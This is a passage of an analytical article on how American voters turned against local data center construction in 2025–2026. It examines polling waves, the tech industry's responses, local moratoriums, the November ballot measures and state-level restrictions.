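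Politicians supplied some of that criticism. In the 2025 elections, Democratic candidates gained ground by blaming data centers for high electricity rates, and analysts credited that stance for the party's wins in the Virginia and New Jersey governor's races, according to Brookings. Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, called for shielding consumers from data centers' electricity costs. When politicians in both parties criticize something, voters have little reason to defend it out of party loyalty. Trump's support for data centers is the main exception, and it may have slowed the shift in opinion among Republicans.

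Political attention could also have resulted from the swing. Candidates read polls, and many adopt a position once they see that it is popular. By December 2025, Change Research had already found a majority opposed to local construction, so candidates had good reason to oppose it too, whatever had changed voters' minds.

### What repeated polls cannot show

Heatmap interviewed different people in each wave, so the voters who began blaming data centers for higher electricity prices may be the same ones who began opposing them, or largely different ones. In May, 71% of voters opposed a data center nearby and 53% blamed data centers for higher prices. The share who did both could be anywhere from 24% to 53% of voters. At least 18% of voters, or about a quarter of all opponents, therefore opposed a data center nearby without blaming data centers for higher prices.

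Even if we knew that the same people had changed their answers to both questions, we would not know which change came first. One voter may read that data centers raise electricity bills and then oppose the one planned nearby. Another may join neighbors who want to save a field, and later come to believe that data centers raise bills. Both would give the same answers in May. Pew's results suggest that some people did reason in the second way. Between January and August, the share who thought data centers were bad for local tax revenue rose by 9 points, as did the share who thought they were bad for local jobs. Tax breaks and fear of losing work to AI may explain part of the change, but people who have turned against something also tend to think worse of everything about it.

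Interviewing the same people several times would help establish which worries came first. Pew draws its respondents from a standing panel, so many of them probably answered in both January and August. Comparing their answers could show whether worry about bills usually came before worry about the local quality of life. Annenberg seems to have followed some of its respondents over time, because it reports that their earlier use of AI did not predict their later opposition to data centers.

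Even if one opinion changed before the other, that would not prove that the first caused the second, because something else, such as a local campaign, could have changed both, one soon after the other. To test for a cause, a pollster could show a random half of respondents a news story about data centers and electricity bills, show the other half an unrelated story, and then ask everyone Heatmap's question. Because respondents were assigned at random, a clear difference in opposition between the two halves would have to come from the story about bills.

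## Why the technology industry had reason to worry

On June 3, Gizmodo wrote that the public had turned against data centers and that technology companies "are freaking out about it." Its evidence was water commitments from Google, a change to SpaceX's filings for its planned share sale, and softer statements about jobs from Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, and Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia. The article did not quote any company on the Heatmap survey.

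The companies were probably not reacting to the survey itself, which Heatmap published on June 2. SpaceX amended its filing on June 1, and Altman spoke on May 26, while Embold was still collecting answers. Google made its announcement on June 3, but a water policy takes more than a day to draw up. The companies could still have been responding to the change in opinion that Heatmap measured, so each item is worth checking.

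### Gizmodo's evidence

Google promised to replenish more water than its sites consume by 2030, help pay for local water systems, avoid water cooling where supplies are at high risk, use more recycled wastewater and report its water use every year. Axios' *Google pushes water standards amid data center backlash* (2026) pointed out that none of these commitments was new. In 2024 Google consumed 7.2 billion gallons of fresh water and replenished about 4.5 billion.

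Willson (2026), in *Google vows $500M for local water projects amid data center push*, described Google's announcement as an attempt to offset local backlash. Bikash Koley, who oversees Google's infrastructure, told Axios that many developers "are not doing it the right way, so people's concerns are legitimate." He also thought a lack of information was feeding distrust. Google seems to have been worried enough to repackage its existing practices, but not panicked.

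The SpaceX filing is weaker evidence. SpaceX, which now owns Musk's AI company xAI, warned investors that drought, competition for local water or restrictions on water use could delay its data centers or make cooling them more expensive. According to TechCrunch's *Water access is now a risk factor in SpaceX's IPO*, the amended filing gave water the same importance as power and processors. The passage doesn't mention public opposition. Angry residents can lead regulators to restrict water use, but a company selling shares has to disclose such a risk even if nobody is protesting.

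Altman told the head of the Commonwealth Bank of Australia that he had been "pretty wrong" about AI's economic impact, because fewer entry-level office jobs had disappeared than he expected. Rogelberg (2026), in *Sam Altman and Dario Amodei are both walking back their AI jobs apocalypse prophecies*, linked the change of tone to the share offerings that OpenAI and its rival Anthropic were reportedly preparing. Huang was more openly concerned with public opinion, though he, like Altman, was not talking about data centers. "I think we're scaring people, and that's irresponsible," he said of executives who blamed layoffs on AI, according to Entrepreneur, and urged them to tell a more optimistic story.

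### Earlier signs of worry

A Microsoft filing from October 2025 is better evidence than what Gizmodo cited. Microsoft told investors that it faced "community opposition, local moratoriums and hyper-local dissent" that could delay construction, according to Bloomberg Government's *Microsoft Warns Investors About Local Opposition to Data Centers* (2025). Heatmap's first wave had found voters evenly split two months earlier, so Microsoft already saw local opposition as a risk before polling showed 71% opposed.

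In January, Fortune (2026) carried an Associated Press report that Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Facebook had not answered questions about the effect of community pushback.

In May, the law firm Nixon Peabody (2026) told clients that a data center project now needed a "social license to operate" as well as a power supply, by which it meant, among other things, community acceptance and protection for electricity customers. Law firms have a reason to stress the danger because they earn fees from worried developers, but Nixon Peabody was writing for the people who choose the sites.

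The closest the industry came to reacting to the polls was when a trade group, the Data Center Coalition, called for educating the public. OpenAI's Chris Lehane blamed "doomers", anger on social media and negative coverage, according to Raw Story's *Industry giants panicking as opposition to AI intensifies with unprecedented speed*. By August, Altman had told Time that "people hate data centers—right now, at least", as Fortune (2026) reported. So Gizmodo was right that the industry was worried, but the worry was at least seven months old, and "freaking out" is stronger than anything these companies had said publicly by early June.

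### How local opposition stops a project

Developers often want to build on land zoned for farming, so they must ask a city council or county board to rezone it or grant a special permit. The members usually hold a public hearing before they vote. Most are elected, sometimes by only a few thousand people, so a room full of angry residents matters to them. In Arizona, city councils unanimously rejected major AI data centers after grassroots campaigns about water, energy and quality of life, according to Perkins Coie's *The Rack Report* (2026).

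Secrecy can hurt a developer at a public hearing. Carbon Direct's *Community Opposition to AI Data Centers* (2026), a set of case studies, lists lack of transparency as a key local concern. Sherwood News reported that Meta applied for generator permits for its Hyperion data center in Louisiana through a subsidiary called Laidley LLC.

Officials can also stop considering applications for a while. In May, rural Hill County, Texas, adopted a one-year moratorium that could affect up to eight planned projects, according to K&L Gates' *People vs. Machines* (2026). Bove (2026) reported in *Tech companies dealing with data center protests locally are fighting a losing battle* that local officials in 38 states had proposed more than 120 moratoriums by June.

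After a developer wins the vote, opponents can still sue the local government for breaking its own rules, perhaps by giving too little notice of a hearing. Developers also sue when a council turns them down. Even a lawsuit that the neighbors eventually lose can delay a project by months, and the developer may then miss the date by which it promised computing power to a customer.

Voters can also replace the officials. The four council members who lost their seats in Festus, Missouri, had backed a data center, and in June a recall effort was advancing against officials in Lowell, Michigan, according to the Joyce Foundation's *Fresh Coast Data Centers Bi Weekly Update* (2026). A new council may not be able to cancel a permit its predecessor granted, but it can refuse the next one. Council members in neighboring towns will have noticed the election losses. Residents sometimes bypass officials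 with a ballot measure, as opponents did in Port Washington, Wisconsin, that spring. The state legislature can go further by halting construction statewide or withdrawing the tax breaks that made a site attractive.

A developer has to get through every one of these stages, so opponents can stop a project by winning at any of them. Suppose a project faces five decisions and has a 90% chance of surviving each. If the decisions are independent, its chance of surviving all five is 0.9⁵, or 59%. If each chance falls to 80%, the project survives only 33% of the time. Decisions in the same county are not independent, since a council that likes a project at one stage will probably like it at the next, so the true drop would be smaller. But a modest loss of goodwill at each stage can still greatly reduce a project's overall chance of survival.

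#### New Florence, Missouri

Two of these stages were visible in New Florence in the spring of 2026. In May, Missouri's Republican governor, Mike Kehoe, announced Google's $15 billion project there, and the White House celebrated on social media the "thousands of construction jobs and hundreds of permanent jobs" it would bring. Heatmap reported that residents were already suing Montgomery County to stop the Amazon project across from Google's site.

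Kehoe and the White House could not count on party loyalty to settle the dispute. Sabrina Cope, an organizer with the opposition group Preserve Montgomery County, told Heatmap that the county had "voted red since I can't even remember" but that residents were "turning up their nose" at the White House's support for such projects. The residents had sued the county, which had to defend the case whatever the governor thought of the investment.

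New Florence shows the risk to the industry, although as of early June the residents had not stopped either project. Google's investment is more than $15 million for each resident of the town, yet a few residents with a lawyer could delay a project of that size.

#### Projects blocked or delayed

Local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion in the first three months of 2026, according to *Q1 2026* (2026) by Data Center Watch, a monitoring project. That was more than in all of 2025, when Data Center Watch counted at least 48 projects worth $156 billion, Fortune (2026) reported. The average value of an affected project fell from about $3.3 billion in 2025 to $1.7 billion in early 2026, either because opponents had begun to challenge smaller projects or because Data Center Watch had become better at finding them.

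"Blocked or delayed" includes projects that were only postponed. Fortune reported six cancellations in 2024, 25 in 2025 and more than 20 in the first quarter of 2026. If those cancellations are among the 75 projects, developers were still pursuing most of the rest. Some of the canceled projects probably also had trouble with financing or power, and a developer can move a project to another county if one rejects it.

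Counts of opposition groups are less reliable. In May, Fortune reported 188 local groups in 40 states. In June, Fortune (2026) reported that the number of active groups had risen from 396 at the end of 2025 to 833. The two articles must use different definitions or data, because 188 is less than half of 396. Data Center Watch also sells its detailed findings, so, like Heatmap Pro, it benefits when developers are nervous.

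The companies were still expanding. On May 11, the credit rating agency Moody's raised its forecast of capital spending by six large data center operators to $785 billion for 2026 and nearly $1 trillion for 2027, according to Fortune. The $130 billion is not directly comparable with those sums, because a project's announced value is usually spread over several years, and annual capital spending includes chips and buildings in other countries. But even companies that could easily afford to lose one site had reason to worry about opposition, because spending on this scale requires finding many willing towns.

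### The question on a national moratorium

A majority of voters in Heatmap's May survey also supported a nationwide halt to new data center construction. Heatmap published the results by party but not the overall percentage or the question's wording.

| Party | Support | Oppose | Neither | Net support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 66% | 19% | 15% | +47 |
| Independents | 58% | 21% | 21% | +37 |
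| Republicans | 55% | 28% | 17% | +27 |

If Democrats, Republicans and independents each made up about a third of the sample, roughly 60% of voters supported a moratorium and 23% opposed one. Republicans' support is surprising because Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez proposed the idea and a Republican president was promoting data centers. Their level of support was hardly distinguishable from that of independents, since the 3-point gap is within the margin of error for groups of about 1,300 people. Voters were as likely to support a moratorium in their own state as a national one.

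At that level of support, at least 11% of voters opposed a data center near home without supporting a national halt. Support for a halt may also be less firm than the 60% suggests. A moratorium sounds temporary and free of drawbacks, and Heatmap's account of the question mentions none. When Morning Consult made voters choose that month between a halt and more building with a larger energy supply, slightly more chose building. It's safe to say that many more voters liked the idea of a pause than disliked it, but much less certain that most would accept the drawbacks.

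State governments were more cautious. According to Data Center Watch, legislators filed more than 300 bills about data centers in the first six weeks of 2026 and proposed statewide moratoriums in 14 states. But by early June no state had a moratorium in force. Maine came closest when its legislature passed a pause on data centers that need at least 20 megawatts of power, but Governor Janet Mills, a Democrat, vetoed it.

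In early June, New York's legislature passed a one-year pause on new permits. The bill went to Governor Kathy Hochul, a Democrat, who had said the month before that data centers were "a local decision for municipalities" but that she was looking at the question "intensely". By August, New York had banned construction, according to Semafor's *US tech leaders stage data center charm offensive* (2026). Illinois took a milder course. Governor J.B. Pritzker, also a Democrat, announced a pause in the state's tax breaks for data centers, which would make them more expensive to build without banning them. He also asked legislators to regulate the industry's water use, energy use and nondisclosure agreements.

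Heatmap saw the caution of politicians in both parties as a mismatch with public opinion, and warned that a veto by Hochul would defy that opinion. This goes a little too far, since a national poll can't show what voters in Maine or New York thought of a particular bill. But the mismatch still gave the industry reason to worry, because in Maine only a governor from the party whose voters most wanted a statewide moratorium on data centers had prevented one.

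### The industry's replies

Most of the industry's replies were about electricity bills. On March 4, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed a "ratepayer protection pledge" at the White House, promising to pay for their data centers' energy rather than pass the cost on to local customers. Thubron called the pledge voluntary and difficult to enforce, and Ruddock (2026), of the advocacy group Free Press, called it nonbinding and unenforceable.

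The pledge addresses a real grievance, since someone has to pay when a power company builds new lines for a data center. But it covers only the seven companies, and a household can't tell from its bill whether they are keeping it. Federal and state regulators could turn the promise into a rule. Thubron reported that by June the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission was preparing to act on how very large users connect to the grid, and that several states were moving toward tougher requirements. The pledge also didn't stop the swing in opinion, since local opposition was much higher in May than in February.

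In February, Amazon's cloud business promoted research showing that its data centers were not raising electricity rates, while Anthropic pledged to offset all its electricity use, a move Heatmap called "a de facto mea culpa". Independent studies of past prices give Amazon's position some support, but they don't settle what will happen as the grid runs short of spare capacity, and people tend to discount research that a company publicizes about itself. Believing Anthropic depends less on trusting its account of past prices and more on trusting it to keep its promise. A voter who heard both companies could reasonably have wondered why one was making amends for a problem that the other said did not exist. Penney, the energy researcher, told Heatmap that the largest operators had "fumbled the comms game".

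Even convincing replies about electricity bills can win over only some opponents, because many people who oppose a nearby data center don't blame data centers for higher prices.

Google's water commitments address another common complaint, but reducing water use can increase electricity use, which people also complain about. Evaporative cooling uses water to carry heat away. Air cooling uses little or no water on site but takes about 10% more energy on average and about 20% more on a hot day, Koley told Axios. A town with plenty of water might be better off with evaporative cooling, which is a sensible engineering argument but hard to make at a public hearing.

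#### Jobs, taxes and China

Supporters of data centers also point to jobs. Rogelberg reports that David Solomon, the chief executive of Goldman Sachs, cited the bank's research finding that data center construction had added 200,000 jobs since 2022. But most construction workers move on when the building is finished. In New Florence, the White House promised only "hundreds" of permanent jobs from Google's $15 billion investment, or more than $15 million per job.

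Tax revenue is a better argument for a small town, because servers are expensive property and a county can tax them every year. The argument is weaker where a state or county has waived much of the tax to attract the project, and Pritzker's decision to pause the tax breaks suggests that some politicians had noticed this.

Arguments about jobs and taxes also mostly answered an objection that few people were making. Pew's January survey had found few adults who thought data centers were mostly bad for either one, and opposition grew anyway. Bove reported that Meta, for example, spent more than $6 million in late 2025 on advertisements in eight states and Washington, D.C., praising data centers' effect on local economies.

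If the United States needs more computing power to stay ahead of China, it needs data centers somewhere. The University of Virginia's National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026) even treats public support as a resource, like land or electricity, that the country could run short of. But someone can accept all of that and still want the data center built in another county. Penney saw a parallel with nuclear power, whose opponents saw the rush to compete with the Soviet Union as a reason to doubt that the plants were safe. In Navigator's December test, a case for building data centers that included competition with China lost to a reply about consumer protection.

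#### Opposition to AI itself

All of these replies assume that opponents object to something a company could fix or pay for. Miquel Vila, the lead analyst at Data Center Watch, doubted this in June, telling Bove, "What they oppose is AI." He argued that people far from any site now saw stopping data centers as a way to stop AI. OpenAI's Drew Pusateri later made much the same point in Axios' *The coming data center comms offensive* (2026), calling data centers an "avatar" for wider fears.

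Vila's claim is probably too sweeping, since many opponents cite water, energy or traffic when pollsters ask for their reasons. It is also convenient for a company to believe, because it makes local concessions look pointless. OpenAI had promised to pay for the energy upgrades its sites required and to write a separate community plan for each of its Stargate data centers, according to Sherwood News. Such a plan might win over a resident worried about their well or power bill, but it offers little, except perhaps a share of the proceeds, to someone who thinks AI will take their job.

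## What polls and voters said from June to December 2026

Opposition kept growing over the summer despite the industry's replies. From August 8 to 13, Embold asked voters Heatmap's question for a fourth time. Of the 2,045 it interviewed, 75% said they would oppose a data center near where they live, including 61% who were strongly opposed. Only 15% would support one, according to Ryan Cooper of The American Prospect, a left-leaning magazine. NationofChange reported that strong supporters had fallen from 13% of voters to 4% in a year.

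In the August wave, net support was −60 overall, −75 among Democrats, −65 among independents and −43 among Republicans. Republicans were now almost as opposed as the whole electorate was in May. Net support among rural voters was −63. In Heatmap's *Fracking Was Never as Unpopular as Data Centers* (2026), Meyer wrote that data centers were about as unpopular in cities and slightly less so in the suburbs. If 500 of the respondents lived in rural areas, their margin of error would be about 6 points, which is larger than the 3-point gap between rural voters and the overall result, so there is little sign in the August results that rural voters were still unusually opposed.

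### A move of 33 points or 61

Commentators gave two figures for the change in opinion over the year. Meyer's 33 points is the rise in opposition alone, while Cooper's 61 points is the fall in net support, from +1 to −60. Only Cooper's figure can be compared with the swing up to May, which Heatmap announced as 49 points but which comes to 51 when calculated from its own percentages. Cooper confusingly called the 75% opposed "net opposition" and the 15% in favor "net support", though neither is a net figure.

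Net support fell by 10 points, from −50 in May to −60 in August, which is more than chance would usually produce. By the formula used for the earlier waves, the margin of error on net support is 2.5 points for May and 3.2 points for August (s = 0.15, o = 0.75, n = 2,045). The margin on the change is √(3.2² + 2.5²), or about 4.1 points, and an allowance for weighting raises it to about 4.3, still less than half the fall. The rise in opposition alone, from 71% to 75%, is weaker evidence of a change, because its margin is about 2.5 points and the unrounded rise could be as small as 3.

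The decline in net support also slowed, from about 8 points a month between February and May to about 4 points a month between May and August. Some slowing was inevitable because three quarters of voters were already opposed.

According to Common Dreams, Justin Slaughter, of the venture capital firm Paradigm, wrote that opponents were "converting supporters not just to neutral but to opposition". The year's totals fit that description. Opposition rose by 33 points, while support fell by 28 and the share on neither side fell by only 5. But the totals don't track individual voters, and much of the early support was weak.

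### Whether opposition was still rising

Two other pollsters found little movement over the summer. Opposition rose in YouGov's polls between the start of June and the end of August, but the rise was small enough to be due to chance. In Texas, 56% opposed local construction in June and 29% supported it. The Texas Politics Project, at the University of Texas, called its August results "statistically indistinguishable" from those. Opposition in Texas could still have grown, because Republicans there were closely divided in August, with 45% in support and 43% opposed. The lack of change is therefore better evidence of a pause than it would be if nearly everyone had already been opposed.

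Later polls point to a further rise in opposition. POLITICO recorded its highest level of opposition in October. In late June, Rasmussen Reports found 52% opposed and 39% in support. In mid-November, its *57% Would Oppose Local Data Center Construction*, based on 1,045 likely voters, put opposition at 57% and support at 35%. Net support fell by 9 points between the two polls, barely more than the margin of error of about 8 points for that change.

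CNBC found much less support than Rasmussen did. Political Wire's *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash* (2026) quotes CNBC's October report that 63% of voters did not want an AI data center nearby and 13% would support one. Among Democrats, 80% were opposed and 4% were supportive. Even Republicans who identified with Trump's MAGA movement were more likely to oppose a data center within 10 miles of home (40%) than to support one (29%). Among people who took a side, opponents made up 83% in CNBC's poll, the same as in Heatmap's August wave, but only 62% in Rasmussen's. TechRadar reported a poll by Decision Desk and SurveyMonkey that found 69% total opposition, between CNBC's figure and Heatmap's.

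The highest figures came from people who had just voted. *Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry 2026) collects three surveys of voters in the November 3 midterm elections. NBC News and CBS News each found 76% opposed to a data center in their community, and the AP Voter Poll found about three-quarters. CBS found 87% of Democrats, 78% of independents and 62% of Republicans opposed. Television networks have often shared a single exit poll, so the identical NBC and CBS figures may come from the same interviews. Exit polls also tend to leave out a neutral answer, which raises the share opposed. But they reach voters differently from Embold's text messages, so their similar results make Heatmap's 75% seem much less likely to be a product of its method.

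Opposition was probably still rising in the autumn, though not every poll showed it. POLITICO's polling, in which many people take neither side, found a 9-point increase between July and October. Heatmap found few undecided voters by August, and the exit polls three months later found about the same level of opposition. Comparing results from different pollsters is a weak way to detect a plateau, but if opposition had kept growing at its spring pace, the exit polls should have found far more than 76%.

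Voters were still more opposed to data centers closer to home. Lundry reported that New Jersey voters surveyed by Stockton University split 40% to 40% on data centers nationally, but 52% opposed them in the state and 65% in their own town. YouGov's national poll in late August was less favorable, with 51% of Americans calling new data centers bad for the country and 20% calling them good.

### Paying people to accept a data center

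On October 21, President Trump suggested on social media that companies could make data centers popular by paying nearby communities or residents a "dividend". The Bitcoin Policy Institute, a think tank, had already promoted the idea, using Alaska's Permanent Fund as its model. The fund pays residents yearly from the state's oil and mineral wealth.

Heatmap had tested something similar earlier that month, when it asked 2,500 registered voters whether a single cash payment would persuade them to accept a data center nearby and, if so, how large it would have to be. A majority chose the option that no amount would be enough. Among those who would take the money, the median price was about $10,000. The average was $146,000 because some people entered $999,999, the survey's maximum.

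Heatmap's headline conclusion was that developers can't pay people enough, and it said Trump's dividend had apparently backfired. The poll supports the first claim better than the second. Trump's post came after the interviews, less than two weeks before the election, and Heatmap has no before-and-after measurement of its effect. A yearly check might also appeal more than a one-time payment to someone who expects to live beside the building for decades.

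A University of Virginia survey in June was more hopeful for developers. It asked adults who did not support a local data center how large a tax rebate would win their support, and most named an amount. The median was $10,000. Another 22% would accept only more than $1 million, which is close to a refusal, and some said that nothing could buy their support.

The matching medians are misleading because Heatmap's covers only people willing to take money, while Virginia's covers people who did not support a data center. If a developer offered everyone $10,000, that would satisfy roughly a quarter of voters in Heatmap's poll, since fewer than half would take any sum and about half of those wanted more. In Virginia's poll, the same offer would win over about half of the non-supporters, if the median counts those who refused any sum. Together with existing supporters, that would be nearly 60% of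 adults.

This gap is harder to explain because the two polls questioned different groups. Heatmap asked everyone, including supporters, who should have been the easiest to satisfy. The Virginia poll asked only people who were opposed or had no opinion, so it should have met more refusals.

The wording probably explains much of the difference. Heatmap's question offered cash and a ready-made way to turn it down. The Virginia poll described a company willing to negotiate, talks with the local government and a tax rebate for all residents, then asked "under what conditions" the respondent would support the project, which implies that some conditions exist. A rebate agreed with the county also sounds more respectable than cash from a developer. Heatmap reported that when the developer NorthPoint offered residents of Hazle Township, Pennsylvania, $10,000 each to back an Amazon-linked project,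 the residents compared the offer to a bribe.

Opinion also hardened between June and October, but probably not enough to turn a majority who would accept a data center on some terms into a majority who would refuse one. To separate the effect of the questions from the change in opinion, a pollster would have to ask each question of a different random half of the same sample.

Virginia calculated that paying $10,000 to every resident of a median-sized county would cost $240 million. A company building a data center worth several billion dollars could afford that. But at the median price, only half of non-supporters would agree, and the other half could still sue or collect signatures for a ballot measure.

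### The November ballot measures

On November 3, voters in ten states decided 47 local measures about data centers, according to Lundry, who built a website to track them. The side favoring restrictions won 46 of the measures and took about 73% of the roughly 260,000 votes.

Restrictions lost only in Harwood, North Dakota. About three-quarters of the 430 voters there rejected a rule that would have required a public hearing and an outside review before the town approved large industrial projects. The rule did not mention data centers, so its defeat is weak evidence that Harwood wanted one.

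Other news organizations support the result, though not all of them counted for themselves. Bloomberg News reported that only one town out of dozens had voted in favor of data centers, but Bloomberg and NPR both mentioned Lundry's tracker, so their coverage may rest partly on it. Trapnell (2026), *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, is a more useful check. This Newsweek article counts 41 measures and agrees with Lundry on 21 measures in Ohio and a single defeat for restrictions, so Lundry's six extra measures must be in other states. Costello and Nissley (2026), in *Here’s how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio*, also reported that Ohio voters had "overwhelmingly" chosen to restrict huge data centers. The figures for total votes come from Lundry alone.

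The measures varied a good deal in content. The table gives the average vote for the restrictive side for each type of measure, using Lundry's classification.

| Type of measure | Number | Average vote for restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory votes on whether to allow data centers | 10 | 81% |
| Votes on a specific project | 6 | 79% |
| Bans on data centers of any size | 4 | 78% |
| Moratoriums and pauses, all in Maine | 7 | 74% |
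| Bans above a certain size or power use | 14 | 71% |
| Rules on procedure that do not mention data centers | 5 | 51% |
| Conditions on data centers seeking a tax break | 1 | 87% |

Most of the size limits applied to data centers using more than 25 megawatts, roughly the average electricity use of 20,000 homes. The categories are somewhat imprecise, since Trapnell lists five outright bans in Ohio alone.

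Voters rejected all 13 measures that would have allowed a data center. The other 34 measures would have restricted development, and voters approved them everywhere except Harwood. A habit of voting no on unfamiliar proposals therefore cannot explain these results.

Lundry concludes that voters reject a data center they can picture and are less sure about a procedure. That is plausible, but the procedural measures also affected other kinds of development. In Grove City, Ohio, a requirement for public votes on big developments passed with 55%. A resident might have opposed it because they worried that it would block a new factory or housing estate.

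#### Why these places do not represent the country

Midterm elections draw more than 100 million voters, so 260,000 votes are about a quarter of 1% of the total. Fewer than 260,000 people cast those votes, because Wilmington, Ohio, had four of the measures and each voter there could vote on all of them.

More importantly, measures like these reach the ballot in places where a dispute already exists. In Wilmington, residents gathered signatures to overturn the council's February decision to rezone about 546 acres for data centers. Hardly anyone would do that in a town that welcomes its data center, or in one that no developer has approached. Ohio, which supplied nearly half of the measures, already had 125 local moratoriums, according to *Ohio already has 125 local data center moratoriums* (Rogelberg, 2026). So the 73% can't be used to estimate national opinion, even though it is close to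 what the exit polls found.

The votes suggest that opposition persisted when people faced real projects with jobs and tax revenue attached. The polls left this in doubt because most people who told Heatmap they would oppose a data center were picturing a hypothetical one. In Ashville, Ohio, about 80% voted to throw out the village's agreement with the developer EdgeConneX for two data centers and a gas plant. Wilmington's voters overturned the rezonings by a similar margin, even though the developer's deal had reportedly collapsed months earlier. The pattern extended beyond villages. Morgan County, Illinois, voted 88% for restrictions, with more than 10,000 ballots cast, and in a partial count in Alhambra, California, a city of 80,000, 83% favored locking in an existing ban.

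### Living costs or AI

Lundry argues that 2026 "wasn't an AI election" but one about the cost of living, in which data centers were the part that voters could see and vote against. The evidence that the cost of living explains how people voted for Congress is much stronger than the evidence that it explains why they voted against data centers.

In NBC's exit poll, 56% said that AI and data centers had played a crucial or major part in how they voted for Congress, compared with 89% for the cost of living and 90% for government corruption. The war in Iran and immigration enforcement also ranked higher. In a TrueDot.ai survey of 1,952 registered voters, data centers ranked 14th of 15 issues, with only 3% naming them as the most important. OpenAI paid for that survey and would presumably prefer the issue to look small, but the issue also ranked well behind living costs in the AP and NBC results.

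TrueDot also tested how easily the way a question is asked can inflate an issue's apparent importance. It asked a random half of its sample how much candidates' positions on data centers had influenced their vote, and 57% answered "a lot" or "some". It asked the other half first whether those positions had influenced their vote at all, and then how much, and only 33% reported any influence. The 24-point difference suggests that part of NBC's 56% comes from people politely saying an issue mattered when asked about it. Rasmussen's statement that opposition to data centers had "a huge impact" on the midterms therefore overstates what the surveys show.

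Some candidates who attacked data centers won, but it's unclear whether the issue gained them votes. Sherrod Brown, a Democrat, won Ohio's Senate race by about five points after running advertisements that called Senator Jon Husted "the face of data centers". Democrats did well across the country, though, and Brown might have won without those advertisements. Candidates clearly believed the issue helped them. A POLITICO analysis in August, which Heatmap cited, found more than 100 campaign advertisements that mentioned data centers and none that praised them.

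Lundry's explanation of the local landslides is less well supported. Higher electricity bills were the most common worry about data centers in TrueDot's survey, but only 23% named them. Another 15% named AI's harms, 15% strain on the grid, and 13% water use. Even if everyone who named the grid was really worried about their bill, more than 60% would still have had some other main concern or none. Lundry also cites a University of Houston poll in which 76% of Texas voters thought they would pay more for electricity if a data center opened in their area, but this doesn't show that they would oppose one for that reason.

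The timing is also a problem for this explanation. Lundry notes that inflation has been the top issue in YouGov's polls since 2022, yet Heatmap found voters evenly split on data centers as late as August 2025. Living costs could have caused the shift only once people began to blame data centers for them. Many did, but that doesn't explain why they singled out data centers among all the things that had become more expensive to supply.

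Opposition to data centers may partly reflect dislike of AI. In an October poll, most Americans said AI was bad for society, according to ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026). The University of Virginia's National Security Institute ran an experiment comparing reactions to data centers, warehouses, nuclear power plants and landfills. It concluded that people weigh the pros and cons of the other facilities, but judge a proposed data center by their opinion of the AI industry. However, power and water use could explain much of the difference, as in Public First's comparison of data centers and warehouses.

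NBC's question grouped AI with data centers, so its results cannot show what voters thought of each. TrueDot also found that 28% said politicians not listening had affected their vote, more than the 23% who cited the facilities themselves, which does not clearly support either side. In Wilmington and Ashville, residents were overruling their own local governments, and some may have cared as much about that as about bills or AI. Lundry is probably right that living costs decided more votes for Congress than AI did, but the available surveys do not show that living costs decided the votes on data centers.

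### Restrictions by December

New York went further than most states. On July 14, Governor Hochul issued an executive order instead of signing the one-year pause that legislators had passed in June. The order pauses state environmental permits for new data centers for up to a year while officials study their effects, NationofChange reported. Developers whose applications the state had already accepted as complete could still receive permits.

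Other governors chose milder measures in August. Pennsylvania imposed new requirements on developers, while Nebraska limited tax incentives and set up a task force, according to Heatmap. In Congress, Representative Josh Riley, a New York Democrat, introduced a bill that would make data center companies pay for the power plants and grid upgrades they need.

That month, Texas began a mandatory audit of data centers connected to the grid under its Republican governor, Greg Abbott. In November, Abbott lost to Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat who had promised a temporary freeze on new data center approvals. A freeze in Texas would affect the industry more than one in most other states because developers have planned so many projects there. Hinojosa does not take office until January 2027, so the promised freeze has not yet begun.

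Local limits were far more numerous. By August, Heatmap Pro had counted more than 530 counties and municipalities that had restricted or banned data centers. Of the 46 victories in the November votes, ten were advisory and six concerned specific projects. The other 30 set general rules, including one in Alhambra, which already had a ban. The ballot measures alone could therefore have raised the count to about 560 at most, although councils were also adopting limits without a public vote.

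The United States has about 3,100 counties and more than 19,000 municipalities, so a developer can still find places without a restriction. But many of those places lack the power lines, land or water that a large data center needs, and communities usually adopt a restriction after a developer has shown interest. The 530 places with restrictions probably include a much larger share of the sites that companies wanted than of all local governments.
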